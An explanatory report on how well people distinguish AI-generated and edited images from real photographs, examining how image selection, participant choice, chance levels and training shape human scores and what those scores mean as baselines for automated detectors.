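# How well people detect AI-generated and edited images, and what their scores imply for automated detectors

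## What people are asked, and what a human baseline is for

Studies of human detection measure how well people can distinguish images generated or edited by AI from photographs taken with a camera. Researchers show participants a series of images, ask where each one came from, and count the correct answers. Many also run the test on automated detectors and report the two scores side by side. Research on the subject grew with text-to-image tools such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a realistic picture. Mistakes can have practical consequences. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, appeared on social media. Network Rail stopped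 trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

### Photographs, generated images and edited images

A photograph records light from a scene that existed. Researchers routinely crop, shrink or compress photographs before a test and still count them as real.

An AI model, called a generator, computes every pixel of a fully generated image, so the image doesn't record a real scene. Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided at each step by the user's written prompt. An older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more convincing images.

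An edited image is a real photograph that someone has partly changed, by hand or with AI. When a generator fills in the changed part, the technique is called inpainting. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) made their edited images automatically. Software picked out an object in a photograph, a second model described it in words, and a generator painted a replacement from the description. Most of the pixels still came from the camera. If a test offers only "real" and "AI" as answers, the experimenter has to decide which is correct for such an image. Roca and colleagues counted theirs as AI. When comparing scores from two tests, it helps to check whether edited images were labeled the same way in both.

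A detector is software that takes an image file and returns a number, usually an estimated probability that the image is generated or edited. Its developers train it on many images whose origin they know, adjusting it until its numbers separate generated or edited images from the others. Generation and editing can leave statistical marks in the pixels that a detector can pick up even if a person wouldn't notice them. *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2024) gives a rather extreme example, involving the seed, a number that determines a diffusion model's starting noise. The researchers had one generator make images from ten different seeds, then trained software to name the seed behind each image. It was right more than 98% of the time.

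The user turns the detector's number into a verdict by setting a cut-off. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) set it at 0.5 for the three detectors they tried in *Can You Trust What You See?*, a study of faked legal evidence, so anything above an even chance counted as synthetic. They also tested four vision-language models, general AI models that accept both pictures and text and need no special training for this task. They instructed each model to examine every image, answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and give a confidence rating and reasons.

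### The three tasks

Most of the research uses the real-or-AI test, in which a typical question is "Is this portrait a real photograph or AI-generated?" Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults one face at a time and asked a question of this form, with two possible answers.

When the task is to find an edit, participants judge whether part of a photograph has been changed and, if so, which part. An overall impression helps less here than in judging whether a whole image is AI-generated, because most of the picture is authentic, and participants may have to search for the change.

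In source identification, participants answer a question such as "Which of these thirteen sources did this image come from?" The thirteen sources are from Xu and colleagues, who trained software to sort images among twelve generators and real photographs. Several of the generators are versions of the same product, such as Midjourney 5.2 and 6. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes a version with four recent commercial generators, among them GPT-Image-2.5 and Grok Imagine Image 2.0, and another that adds four open-source generators. In other studies, the candidate sources are cameras.

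A score on any of these tasks means little without its chance level, the score a person would expect from guessing. On a real-or-AI test with equal numbers of both kinds of image, chance is 50%. On a test that asks which of thirteen equally common sources an image came from, it is 7.69%. A score of 40% is therefore worse than chance on the first test but about five times chance on the second. For edited images, the chance level depends on whether people are asked if an image was edited or where, because a location is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer.

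The number of answer options can change a score a lot, even when the images stay the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on general questions about images, unrelated to AI generation. On one set of 192 questions, participants who knew the question beforehand and could look for as long as they liked got 73.6% right with two options and 57.8% with the original, longer lists. Chance also fell, from 50% to about 25%, so the lower score was further above chance.

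An uneven mix of real and AI images makes accuracy harder to interpret. In the online quiz that Roca and colleagues ran, about two thirds of the images were AI-generated or edited. Flipping a coin would still have scored 50%, but answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, more than the 62% that players averaged. Scoring the two kinds of image separately avoids this problem.

### Where the true answer comes from

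Marking an answer right or wrong requires knowing the truth about the image, which researchers call ground truth. In all three tasks, the ground truth is a fact about the image's history, and the evidence for it is a record of how the image was made.

Experimenters usually make the generated images themselves, so they can easily record where each one came from. Tan and colleagues ran 200 prompts through six generators and so knew the origin of all 1,200 images. The same record provides the correct answers for source identification. For an edited image, the editor can save an outline of the changed area.

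Real photographs take more work to verify. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 149 from the internet and confirmed details such as the creation date, photographer and publisher. Other researchers rely on a collection's age. Kim and Kim took their real faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public set of photographs from 2019, before text-to-image generators could produce a convincing portrait.

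Sometimes the only record of whether an image is real is a person's word. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures and videos for others to judge. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) used the posts whose submitters already knew the answer and sent it privately to the forum's software, which published it after the voting period. Other submitters post because they don't know the answer. Their posts attract just as much argument, but nobody can compute accuracy from them, even when the commenters firmly agree.

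And agreement can be wrong. Of the 166 real items that Elmas could check, the community's overall verdict was "AI" on 55.

In many other tasks, human opinion defines the correct answer. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) includes both kinds of task. Its 550 participants first rated faces for attractiveness, then looked at the same faces again and classified each as a photograph or AI-generated. The researchers wanted to measure the participants' opinions of attractiveness, so the group as a whole could not be wrong about that, but everyone could be wrong about a face's origin, which was on record. Elmas's study has a similar split. The forum's verdicts are checked against what the submitters knew, but when Elmas used language models to sort the comments by type of reasoning, the results were checked against human annotators' labels.

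A real-or-AI test checks answers against a record of how each image was made, so a detector can be right about an image that every person got wrong. If human labels defined the correct answers instead, any disagreement with them would count as an error, and a detector could at best match them. The human score on a real-or-AI test measures how well some people did, and the test's design doesn't prevent a detector from exceeding it.

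### Why papers report a human baseline

A human baseline is the score people reach on a task, reported for comparison with a machine's. Its oldest use is to show that the task can be done. If people get 95% of a set of visual questions right and a model gets 60%, then the questions can be answered from the pictures and the model has room to improve. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced similar tests for vision-language models. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of the 47 that stated human accuracy, 40 reported a figure above 70%.

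The baseline also helps readers interpret a score, since "above most adults" is easier to understand than 80% alone. Some reporting standards now call for one, including *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology. Under that standard, developers should either report a human baseline or explain why they have none and justify what they use instead.

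In image detection, the human score can also be the main result. Kamali and colleagues (2025) define a picture's photorealism by how poorly people distinguish it from a photograph, so low accuracy means a realistic picture. This definition is reasonable, but it only describes how realistic pictures look to people, not how well software can detect them.

Unlike most visual benchmarks, real-or-AI tests often have a low human baseline. A high baseline proves that a task is possible, but what a low one proves is much less obvious. Writers have used low baselines in two ways.

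### Two claims built on a low score

The first, the limit claim, is that a low human score shows the task is near the limit of what any detector can do. On this reasoning, if attentive people can't find a difference between real and generated pictures, there is probably very little difference to find. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) draws a narrower conclusion from an average score of 54%, that the telling visual cues are "either extremely subtle or effectively absent for most users". The limit claim extends this conclusion from most users to every possible observer, including software. This assumes that human eyes could pick up whatever separates the two kinds of image, and machine-readable traces are the obvious reason to doubt that. To settle the question, we need to define the ceiling, the highest accuracy any detector could reach from the image alone.

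The yardstick claim is that detectors should be held to the human score, so a detector succeeds if it does better than people and fails if it does worse. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) has a mild version: it cites a finding that people classify only 61% of images correctly, notes that the best detectors do far better, and concludes that detectors should support human judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, rank 19 vision-language models against adults of different ages on the same faces. They call the score of young adults a "ceiling", which the best models matched in June 2026 and passed in July. Models can pass this ceiling, so it is different from the one in the limit claim. The weakness of the yardstick claim is that it bases the standard on how well people happen to do, when it might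 be better to base it on what the detector is for. A detector that beats 61% may still be too inaccurate for a court or a newspaper.

The two claims can also conflict. Suppose people score 55% on a set of images and a detector scores 95% on the same set. Under the yardstick claim, the detector has done very well. But the same result contradicts the limit claim, at least for those images, because it shows that a much higher score than people's was possible. Someone who accepts both claims has to apply them to different cases.

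Both depend on the human score being stable, and it may not be. When Kang and colleagues varied how long people saw each picture and whether the question came first, average accuracy on the same items ranged from 67% to 81%. They conclude that a human score reported without its protocol can't support specific claims about how hard a task is or how models compare with people. Their questions were not about AI generation, but nothing in the published scores on real-or-AI tests suggests that those scores are more stable.

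Those scores run from about 50% to about 85%. Students judging faces in *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49%, close to Pavão's 54%. Two groups tested for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) scored 60% and 69%, and Tan and colleagues' participants scored 65%. The intelligence analysts in the 2026 study by Kamali and colleagues scored 72% before any training, and Kim and Kim's participants averaged 85%.

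The tests at the top and bottom of that range both used faces, and both took their real photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. The generated faces came from an older GAN in the 49% test and from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in the 85% test, so people scored higher on the test with the newer generators. The age of the technology therefore doesn't determine the score by itself. Much of the spread comes from which images the experimenters picked, whom they asked, and how they counted the answers.

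## Choosing the images

In their 2025 experiment, Kamali and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion picture that 37% of viewers had recognized as AI-generated and ran its prompt through the same software twelve more times. Viewers recognized the most convincing of the new pictures 42% of the time and the least convincing 83% of the time. An experimenter who needed one picture from that prompt could therefore have ended up with one that most people fail to recognize as AI-generated or one that most people recognize.

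The choice of pictures alone can move a human score by tens of percentage points.

### How three experiments picked their pictures

Roca and colleagues at Microsoft built their quiz from about 350 real photographs and 700 AI images. Most of the AI images came from diffusion models such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The rest were GAN faces and edited photographs. Each game showed 15 pictures drawn at random. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made roughly 287,000 judgments.

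The Microsoft team wanted to show the average output of AI generators rather than the most deceptive pictures. For each generator, they included both pictures with obvious faults and more challenging ones. The sample isn't random, because the researchers decided how many of each to include. The proportion of easy pictures varied between generators, and the team warns readers not to rank the generators by the results.

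Kamali and colleagues were more selective. They wrote prompts for scenes similar to those in their 149 real photographs, generated more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that didn't look AI-generated at first glance. Their public website collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people. Some of those judgments came from a second phase with pictures that nobody had picked by hand.

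Pavão set out to test only hard cases. The collection held 120 pictures, all of men or women. The real ones came from CC12M, a large set of captioned images from the web, and their captions served as prompts for Midjourney 7. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The defense is that people who post AI portraits online also choose their best attempts. That's reasonable, but it means the score applies to carefully chosen pictures, and the paper's title, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, is a much broader claim.

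| Experiment | How the researchers chose the AI images | Correct on AI images | Correct on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | A mix of easy and hard | 63% | about 60% |
| Kamali and colleagues | The most realistic 450 of more than 3,000 | 76% | 74% |
| Pavão | The most realistic of several runs per prompt | 52% | 56% |

(The 60% is a calculation from the quiz's published totals.)

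Kamali and colleagues picked harder pictures than the Microsoft team did, but their participants scored higher. The two collections differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. For example, the Microsoft quiz included GAN faces and edited photographs, and players got fewer than half of each right.

The Kamali collection also became harder during the analysis. To study ambiguous cases, the researchers dropped every picture that more than 90% of people had judged correctly, which removed 68 AI images and only 4 real ones. Putting the 68 back would raise the average score on AI images from 76% to about 79%.

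Comparisons within one experiment are more informative, since the procedure and the pool of participants stay roughly constant.

### What the picture shows

Kamali and colleagues grouped their pictures by the complexity of the scene. People recognized 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures of one person, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups. These averages only partly support the researchers' conclusion that accuracy rises with complexity, because candid groups, the most complex scenes, scored barely above portraits. The difference is clearer among the most deceptive pictures, as 16% of portraits but only 3% of posed groups fell in the lowest-scoring tenth of the collection.

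The averages probably understate the effect. Scenes other than portraits were difficult to generate without visible errors, and the 90% rule removed the pictures with the most obvious faults. Portraits are easier to generate because the pose is simple and the background is often blurred.

Results conflict on whether people judge faces or landscapes more accurately. In the Microsoft quiz, people scored 65% on pictures of people and 59% on landscapes, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). In an earlier test of 50 people, reported in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), they scored about 65% on pictures of men and women, 56.5% on landscapes and 50.8% on objects. Cooke and colleagues (2024) found the reverse among 1,276 people, who scored 46.6% on faces and 54.4% on landscapes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and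 Thomas, 2025) reports both of these last two results but doesn't explain why they differ.

The generator may account for some of the disagreement over whether images of people are easy to judge. People were the easiest subject in the Microsoft quiz overall, yet its GAN faces fooled about 55% of viewers, TechSpot reported. A tightly cropped GAN face and a full-length diffusion picture with visible hands both count as "people", so a researcher could make the category easy or hard by changing the proportion of each.

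### Faults in the picture, and the time to find them

Researchers call the visible faults that generators leave behind artifacts. Kamali and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- anatomical, such as an extra finger
- stylistic, such as waxy skin or cinematic lighting
- functional, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket
- violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions
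- sociocultural, such as swimsuits at a funeral

The researchers then labeled the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of people had recognized by kind of fault. Average accuracy was similar for the three common kinds, at 64.1% for functional faults, 64.9% for stylistic and 65% for anatomical. But about a third of the pictures with functional faults scored between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, compared with just over a fifth for the other two kinds.

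People seem to overlook functional faults. These were the most common kind, present in 58.7% of the labeled pictures, but only 21% of participants' comments mentioned them, while 61% mentioned anatomy. People will therefore score higher on a collection full of bad hands than on one full of bad tennis rackets, even if both contain the same number of mistakes. Some participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024) also gave "general impression" as the main reason for their judgment, which the researchers take as a sign that a picture without visible artifacts can still arouse suspicion.

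People need time to find faults in an image. After a participant's first five pictures, the Kamali website showed each further picture for a randomly chosen time. With one second, people were right about 72% of the time on both AI and real images. With five seconds, they were right 77% of the time on both. Accuracy on real photographs then leveled off, while accuracy on AI images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. Extra time helped people most with functional faults. Accuracy on those pictures rose by 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for pictures with anatomical or stylistic faults.

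Time limits can change which images count as hard. In the Kamali experiment, accuracy on one AI image rose from 27% with one second of viewing to 70% with twenty. The share of AI images on which people scored below 50% fell from 43% to 17% over the same range. Pavão also found that slower answers were more often right, but those participants set their own pace, so careful people may simply have taken longer. That explanation doesn't apply to the Kamali experiment, which assigned viewing times at random.

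### How much hand-picking matters

The check described at the start of this section was part of a larger one, in which Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their hand-picked AI images, ranging from hard to easy, and generated at least 11 new pictures from each prompt. They showed all 482 new pictures. The hand-picked originals were harder to recognize than 84% of the new ones.

The new pictures scored on average 31 points higher than originals that 30% to 50% of people had recognized, and 4 points higher than originals that more than 80% had recognized. Part of this pattern comes from sorting the originals by score, since a picture with an unusually low score is likely to be harder than new ones from the same prompt, whoever picked it. But the overall gap is too large to ignore, so scores on hand-picked images don't show how well people would do on a generator's ordinary output.

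For 21 of the 39 prompts, though, the hand-picked original was no harder to recognize as AI-generated than the hardest of the new pictures, so running the prompt a dozen more times was often enough to match the researchers' choice. The prompt also mattered. Prompts whose original was easy to recognize tended to give easy pictures again, with a correlation of 0.53 between the original's score and the average score of the new pictures from the same prompt. For example, a request for a faculty portrait gave convincing results, but a request for a family photo of an astronaut with a husband and two toddlers did not.

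Hand-picking can affect which generator looks best. It lowered people's scores by 19 points for Firefly, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and only 7.8 for Midjourney. Among the hand-picked portraits, Midjourney's were slightly easier to recognize (76%) than Stable Diffusion's (74%) and Firefly's (73%), but the order could well have been different with unpicked portraits.

### The generator and its date

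Newer generators usually make more convincing pictures, so an old score may be out of date. American adults identify AI images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

The wording suggests that both figures are hit rates, the share of AI images that people correctly called AI. If so, whether 54% is "close to chance", as the title describes it, also depends on how often people call real photographs AI. If they do so 54% of the time, they can't tell the two apart at all. If they do so only 20% of the time, they are right on 67% of an even mix of AI images and real photographs, well above chance. If 54% is instead overall accuracy on an even mix, it is close to chance. On either reading,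 the 17-point drop suggests that the newer images are harder to detect, provided people didn't simply become less willing to answer "AI".

Högemann and colleagues found that detection rates can differ widely between generators within a single test. In April 2025 they asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge 25 real photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. They had added a camera-style file name to some of the prompts to make the AI images look more like photographs. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The average for the other four generators works out to about 72%, more than 40 points higher among the same people.

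But the researchers selected only five images from each generator. Pictures from one prompt can vary a lot, so some of FLUX.1-dev's success may come from those five pictures and not from the generator in general. Quoting the 29% as the model's detection rate would be risky.

Scores haven't fallen steadily over the years either. Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested people on GAN faces before the current text-to-image tools were common. According to a summary by Högemann and colleagues, participants scored 48.2% without training, about what guessing would produce, and 59% after learning about typical flaws. Those faces were one narrow kind of picture. Diffusion models brought pictures of almost any scene, and many of those were easier to spot. The same summary reports that Pocol and colleagues (2024) measured 61% on a mix of real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

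Roca and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the old GAN faces are still so hard to detect. The GANs were trained on ordinary snapshots and reproduced that look, while popular diffusion models tend to produce a polished studio style that the public has learned to recognize. But prompting can change that style. The researchers show pictures from Flux Pro, a newer model that they left out of the quiz, which pass for amateur photographs because they were prompted to look that way. They expected their 62% score to overstate people's ability by the time they published it in 2025. Both their pictures and those of Kamali and colleagues date from 2024, so neither score is a good guide to how well people detect images from the generators of late 2026.

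### Why real photographs can be the hardest pictures

Half the images in a balanced test are real photographs, but experimenters tend to choose these less carefully. In the Microsoft quiz, only three of more than 1,000 pictures had success rates below 20%, and all three were real. TechSpot reports their rates as 12%, 14% and 18%. The hardest AI images, at 21% and 23%, came from Amazon's Titan model, using a real image as a guide to composition and style.

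The three photographs came from the United States National Archives and showed the American military. In the lowest-scoring one, troops stand near a helicopter in Afghanistan. A fast shutter has frozen the rotor blades, and the light and color look unnatural. Roca and colleagues point out that all three resemble AI output in style. Someone who has learned that AI pictures look dramatic and too perfect will mistake a dramatic photograph for an AI picture.

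A picture can contain proof that it's AI-generated, such as a hand with six fingers, but almost nothing visible proves that a photograph is real. Kamali and colleagues say this is why participants recognized the easiest AI image 99% of the time but the easiest photograph only 92% of the time. Participants recognized one real photograph only 28% of the time, a lower rate than for any AI image in the collection.

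The source of the real photographs affects the score. Högemann and colleagues took theirs from the free photo sites Unsplash and Pixabay, where many pictures are carefully lit and edited. People would probably have found holiday snapshots easier to accept as real. Kamali and colleagues suggest that retouching is one reason real portraits are hard to judge. An experimenter could lower the human score by choosing more polished photographs, without changing the AI images.

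Subject matter can give the answer away too. If all the real pictures show street scenes and all the AI ones show astronauts, participants will soon notice. To prevent this, Pavão matched the two sets by using the real photographs' captions as prompts. However, a participant who sees two similar pictures may guess that one is the AI version of the other. People may also remember famous photographs, so Pavão removed obvious celebrities. The Kamali website let participants tick a box if they had seen a picture before, and the researchers discarded those answers. A real portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. received the most ticks.

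### Selecting images by human error

Some collections consist of pictures that have already fooled people. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-Generated Image Detection*, built one called Chameleon to test detectors. They gathered more than 150,000 AI images from websites where artists share such work, then removed duplicates, small files and unsuitable content. For each remaining image, two annotators from a group of 20 independently judged whether it could have been taken with a camera. The researchers kept only the 11,170 images that both annotators took for real.

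The annotators' hit rate on the final collection is zero because the researchers removed every image that either annotator had caught. New viewers would score above zero, but their score would still depend on this filter. In a made-up set of 1,000 AI images, for example, viewers catch 90% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half, or 65% overall.

Two annotators both miss an easy image with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and a hard one with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the filter keeps about 5 easy images and 180 hard ones. New viewers would catch about 41% of these 185 images. The score has dropped by 24 points, although the generator and the viewers' ability haven't changed. A third annotator would lower it a little further.

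The way the images were selected guarantees a low human score on such a collection, so the score measures neither human ability nor the quality of AI images in general. Citing it as evidence that people can no longer recognize AI images would be circular.

Yan and colleagues also filtered only the AI images, keeping those that had passed as real. They gathered real photographs from Unsplash with the same search terms and sorted them by subject, but didn't require that anyone had mistaken them for AI. Because of this selection, people tested on the full collection might well score below 50%, even if they do no worse than chance on unfiltered images.

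Results for detectors on Chameleon are more informative, because the researchers didn't choose the images for having fooled detectors. They tested nine existing detectors, and almost all classified most of the AI images as real. This doesn't show that the detectors failed for the same reasons as the annotators. The images were also larger and more heavily reworked by their creators than those in earlier test sets.

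Hand-picking by an experimenter is a weaker filter of the same kind. Pavão kept the most realistic of several portraits, relying on one person's judgment where Chameleon used two annotators. This selection therefore also explains some of the gap between the 54% in that test and the higher scores elsewhere, though nobody has measured how much.

### What to report about the images

Anyone who publishes a human score should give readers enough information to judge what kind of pictures it applies to:

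- **The generators.** Name each one with its version, the date of generation and the number of images it contributed. Kamali and colleagues used Midjourney 5 and 6 and Pavão used Midjourney 7, so the product's name alone doesn't identify the generator.
- **The selection.** Say how many images the team generated for each one it kept, who chose, and what they were looking for. If possible, test some unpicked images from the same prompts as well.
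- **Later removals.** If the team dropped images because of how people answered, give the score with and without them.
- **The real photographs.** State where they came from, how the team verified them, whether they are polished or casual, and how closely their subjects match those of the AI images.
- **The viewing conditions.** Give the display time and any resizing or compression, since a damaged file can hide the evidence.

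The report should also include a score for every image, or at least the range, because an average doesn't show how much the images differ. In Pavão's test, the average was 54%, but scores for individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so some images fooled most people and others fooled few.

A margin of error may apply only to the images tested. Kamali and colleagues give a 95% interval of 72.4% to 72.9% for people's accuracy on AI portraits. The interval is narrow because it rests on a very large number of judgments, but it describes accuracy only on those particular portraits. More participants would narrow it further without showing how well people do on other portraits. A claim about AI images in general also has to account for the images being a sample, usually a small one. Högemann and colleagues did this with a statistical model that treats both participants and images as random draws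 from larger groups. Such a model gives wider, more realistic margins, but it can't correct for hand-picking, because it assumes the images were drawn at random.

Publishing the images helps most. Kamali et al. and Pavão released their images along with people's answers, so other teams can test new participants or a detector on the same images.

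## Choosing and preparing the judges

On one set of portraits, adults in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and adults in their sixties 65.9% of the time. A detector that got 75% on the same portraits would do worse than the younger group but better than the older one, so whether it outperforms people depends on which group it is compared with.

### Who takes an online test

Both groups took part in Kim and Kim's online experiment, which ran from August 2025 to January 2026. The researchers shared the link in online communities and on social media and relied on people to pass it on. They did not pay participants, but gave them a report of their score at the end, with a title and picture based on it.

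After four practice portraits with feedback, each person judged 20 more without feedback or a time limit. Ten were real, five came from ChatGPT-4o and five from Imagen 3. The researchers kept only first attempts by people aged 20 to 69, which left 1,664 of the 1,843 records.

Kim and colleagues later used the public data to break down the 85% average by age: 88.5% for people in their 20s, 87.7% in their 30s, 80.5% in their 40s, 71.8% in their 50s and 65.9% in their 60s. The average is close to the youngest groups' scores because far more young people than old took the test. If the five groups counted equally, it would be about 79%.

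Four out of five participants used a phone. Those on a computer scored 3.65 points higher, and their accuracy fell more slowly with age, by 0.23 points per year compared with 0.61 on phones. Small screens may explain part of the apparent effect of age. But participants chose their own devices, and the few older ones who chose a computer may have been unusually comfortable with technology. Separating the effects of age and screen size would require assigning devices at random.

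Self-selection probably raised the scores too. People who click on a test like this are likely to be interested in AI images, and people who did well have more reason to share it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, which could differ between age groups. The results are a good reason to report participants' ages, but they don't show how well 65-year-olds in general would do.

Twenty portraits are also too few to measure one person's ability. Someone who is right 85% of the time in the long run has about a 4% chance of getting all 20 right. Among 1,664 such people, about 65 would get a perfect score by luck. Luck largely averages out in a group's score, but it matters when picking the best judges.

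### People chosen for skill

Super-recognizers are people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University tested whether this ability helps people detect AI-generated faces. They compared 36 super-recognizers with 89 motivated volunteers. Everyone judged 200 faces, half of them real, and rated their confidence in each answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that the super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%.

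The super-recognizers also beat a more typical sample by 15%. If that means percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, which is worse than guessing. The motivated volunteers would then have beaten the typical sample by about 8 points, slightly more than the super-recognizers' lead over the volunteers. So a control group's motivation and ability can matter as much as the experts' exceptional skill.

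AI faces tend to be unusually average, with symmetrical features and ordinary proportions. Super-recognizers were more likely to call a face AI if it was closer to the average, but the volunteers showed no such pattern. Dolan reports that super-recognizers were more often right when they felt sure, but the volunteers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A newsroom may therefore gain nothing by relying on its most confident colleague.

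Two features of the images limit these results. The researchers had screened out faces with obvious flaws, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). The faces also seem to have come from an older generator, StyleGAN2. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) names that generator when citing what appears to be an earlier version of the study. The 57.3% result is therefore weak evidence of how super-recognizers would do on pictures from current generators.

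A face-recognition test is also a crude way to pick judges, because some of the ordinary volunteers did better than some super-recognizers. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* reports that general skill at recognizing objects predicts performance on AI faces, after allowing for age, gender and intelligence. The simplest way to find good judges may be to test them on AI images.

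Professional knowledge made a larger difference in an older test on art. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti et al., 2024) tested whether people could distinguish human work from AI images in seven styles, including watercolor, anime and photography. The AI images came from generators of the time, such as Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3.

| Judges | Overall accuracy | Human works called AI | AI images called human |
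|---|---|---|---|
| 177 paid online workers | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| 13 artists experienced at spotting AI images | 83% | 21% | 15% |

On photographs alone, the online workers scored 63% and the professional artists 76%, so the artists' advantage wasn't limited to drawing and painting. Some of that advantage may come from motivation, because the artists had volunteered in response to a call on social media. The researchers also left out every "not sure" answer, which favors people who decline to judge the difficult pictures.

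The 13 experts were better than the other artists mainly at catching AI images. They mistook human work for AI almost as often as the others did. When they saw their results, many explained that they had taken a human's mistake for a machine's. In one human painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the shadow of a window latch didn't quite line up with the latch.

Experience with some generators may not help with others. The experts caught only 65% of the images from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the major generators, while the larger group of artists caught 75%. Ha and colleagues suggest that the experts had learned the faults of popular generators and weren't yet used to Firefly's. But the experts' figure probably comes from only about two dozen judgments, so the difference could be due to chance.

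### What training adds

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online talk about the faults that generators leave in images, and then judged 40 different images. The researchers randomized which set of images each analyst saw first, so the result doesn't depend on one set being easier. Across 2,544 judgments, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% interval: 2.7 to 15.4 points).

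Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Since the test had about equal numbers of real and AI images, accuracy on AI images must have risen by only about 4 points. This pattern is unusual because training on visible faults often makes people more suspicious of every picture. In an earlier experiment on GAN faces by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. The analysts' gain on real photographs is uncertain, though, with an interval of 0.7 to 27.7 points.

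All the analysts heard the talk between the two tests, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A second group that took both tests without the talk would show how much. The second test also followed immediately, so it can't show whether the analysts would still do better a month later. The examples in the talk came from the same three generators as the test images (Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion), so the results don't show how well the training works for others.

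Gray and colleagues gave people only about five minutes of training. They showed them AI faces with flaws such as a single middle tooth or a strange hairline, gave feedback on ten practice judgments, and then showed the flawed faces again. The test used real photographs and faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Separate groups took it with and without training.

When people saw one face at a time, untrained super-recognizers caught 41% of the AI faces and trained ones caught 64%. Among ordinary participants, untrained people caught 31% and trained people 51%. Trained people may have caught more partly because they were more willing to answer "not real", since untrained people leaned toward "real" and trained people leaned neither way.

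A second experiment avoided this problem by showing a real face and an AI face side by side and asking which was AI. A general suspicion of faces can't help with that choice. Five minutes of training still improved scores. Super-recognizers scored 54% without it and 64% with it, while ordinary participants scored below chance without it (42%) and about chance with it (48%).

Gray and colleagues didn't retest participants at a later date, but they mention that the effect of another team's training lasted at least 20 days. They also expect this kind of training to become less effective as generators leave fewer flaws in their images.

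A newer method teaches people to pay attention to overall impressions of a face rather than flaws. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to use six impressions: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Everyone improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants made almost no mistakes. The researchers also tested people twice without training, which the analyst study had not done, and ruled out practice as the explanation for the improvement.

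A Canadian team repeated the training online with new participants. The training took less than an hour and raised detection accuracy by nearly 30%, according to MacLaurin in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. But it has been shown to work only on StyleGAN faces. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the researchers next want to find out whether it works on other AI faces, and that they are still working on making the benefits last.

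In February 2026, ANU said the super-recognizers' limited success suggested that this skill was hard to teach, but by July several of the same researchers had trained people to see a difference that was already visible in the faces. A low score from untrained people is therefore weak evidence that a picture contains no visible clues.

### Pooling several people's votes

Several people can also judge the same picture and go with the majority. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the probability that all three or exactly two are right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.62, the average score in the Microsoft quiz, this is 0.24 + 0.44, or about 68%.

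But voting lowers accuracy on pictures that most people misjudge. For the hardest photograph in that quiz, with *p* = 0.12, the majority of three is right only 4% of the time.

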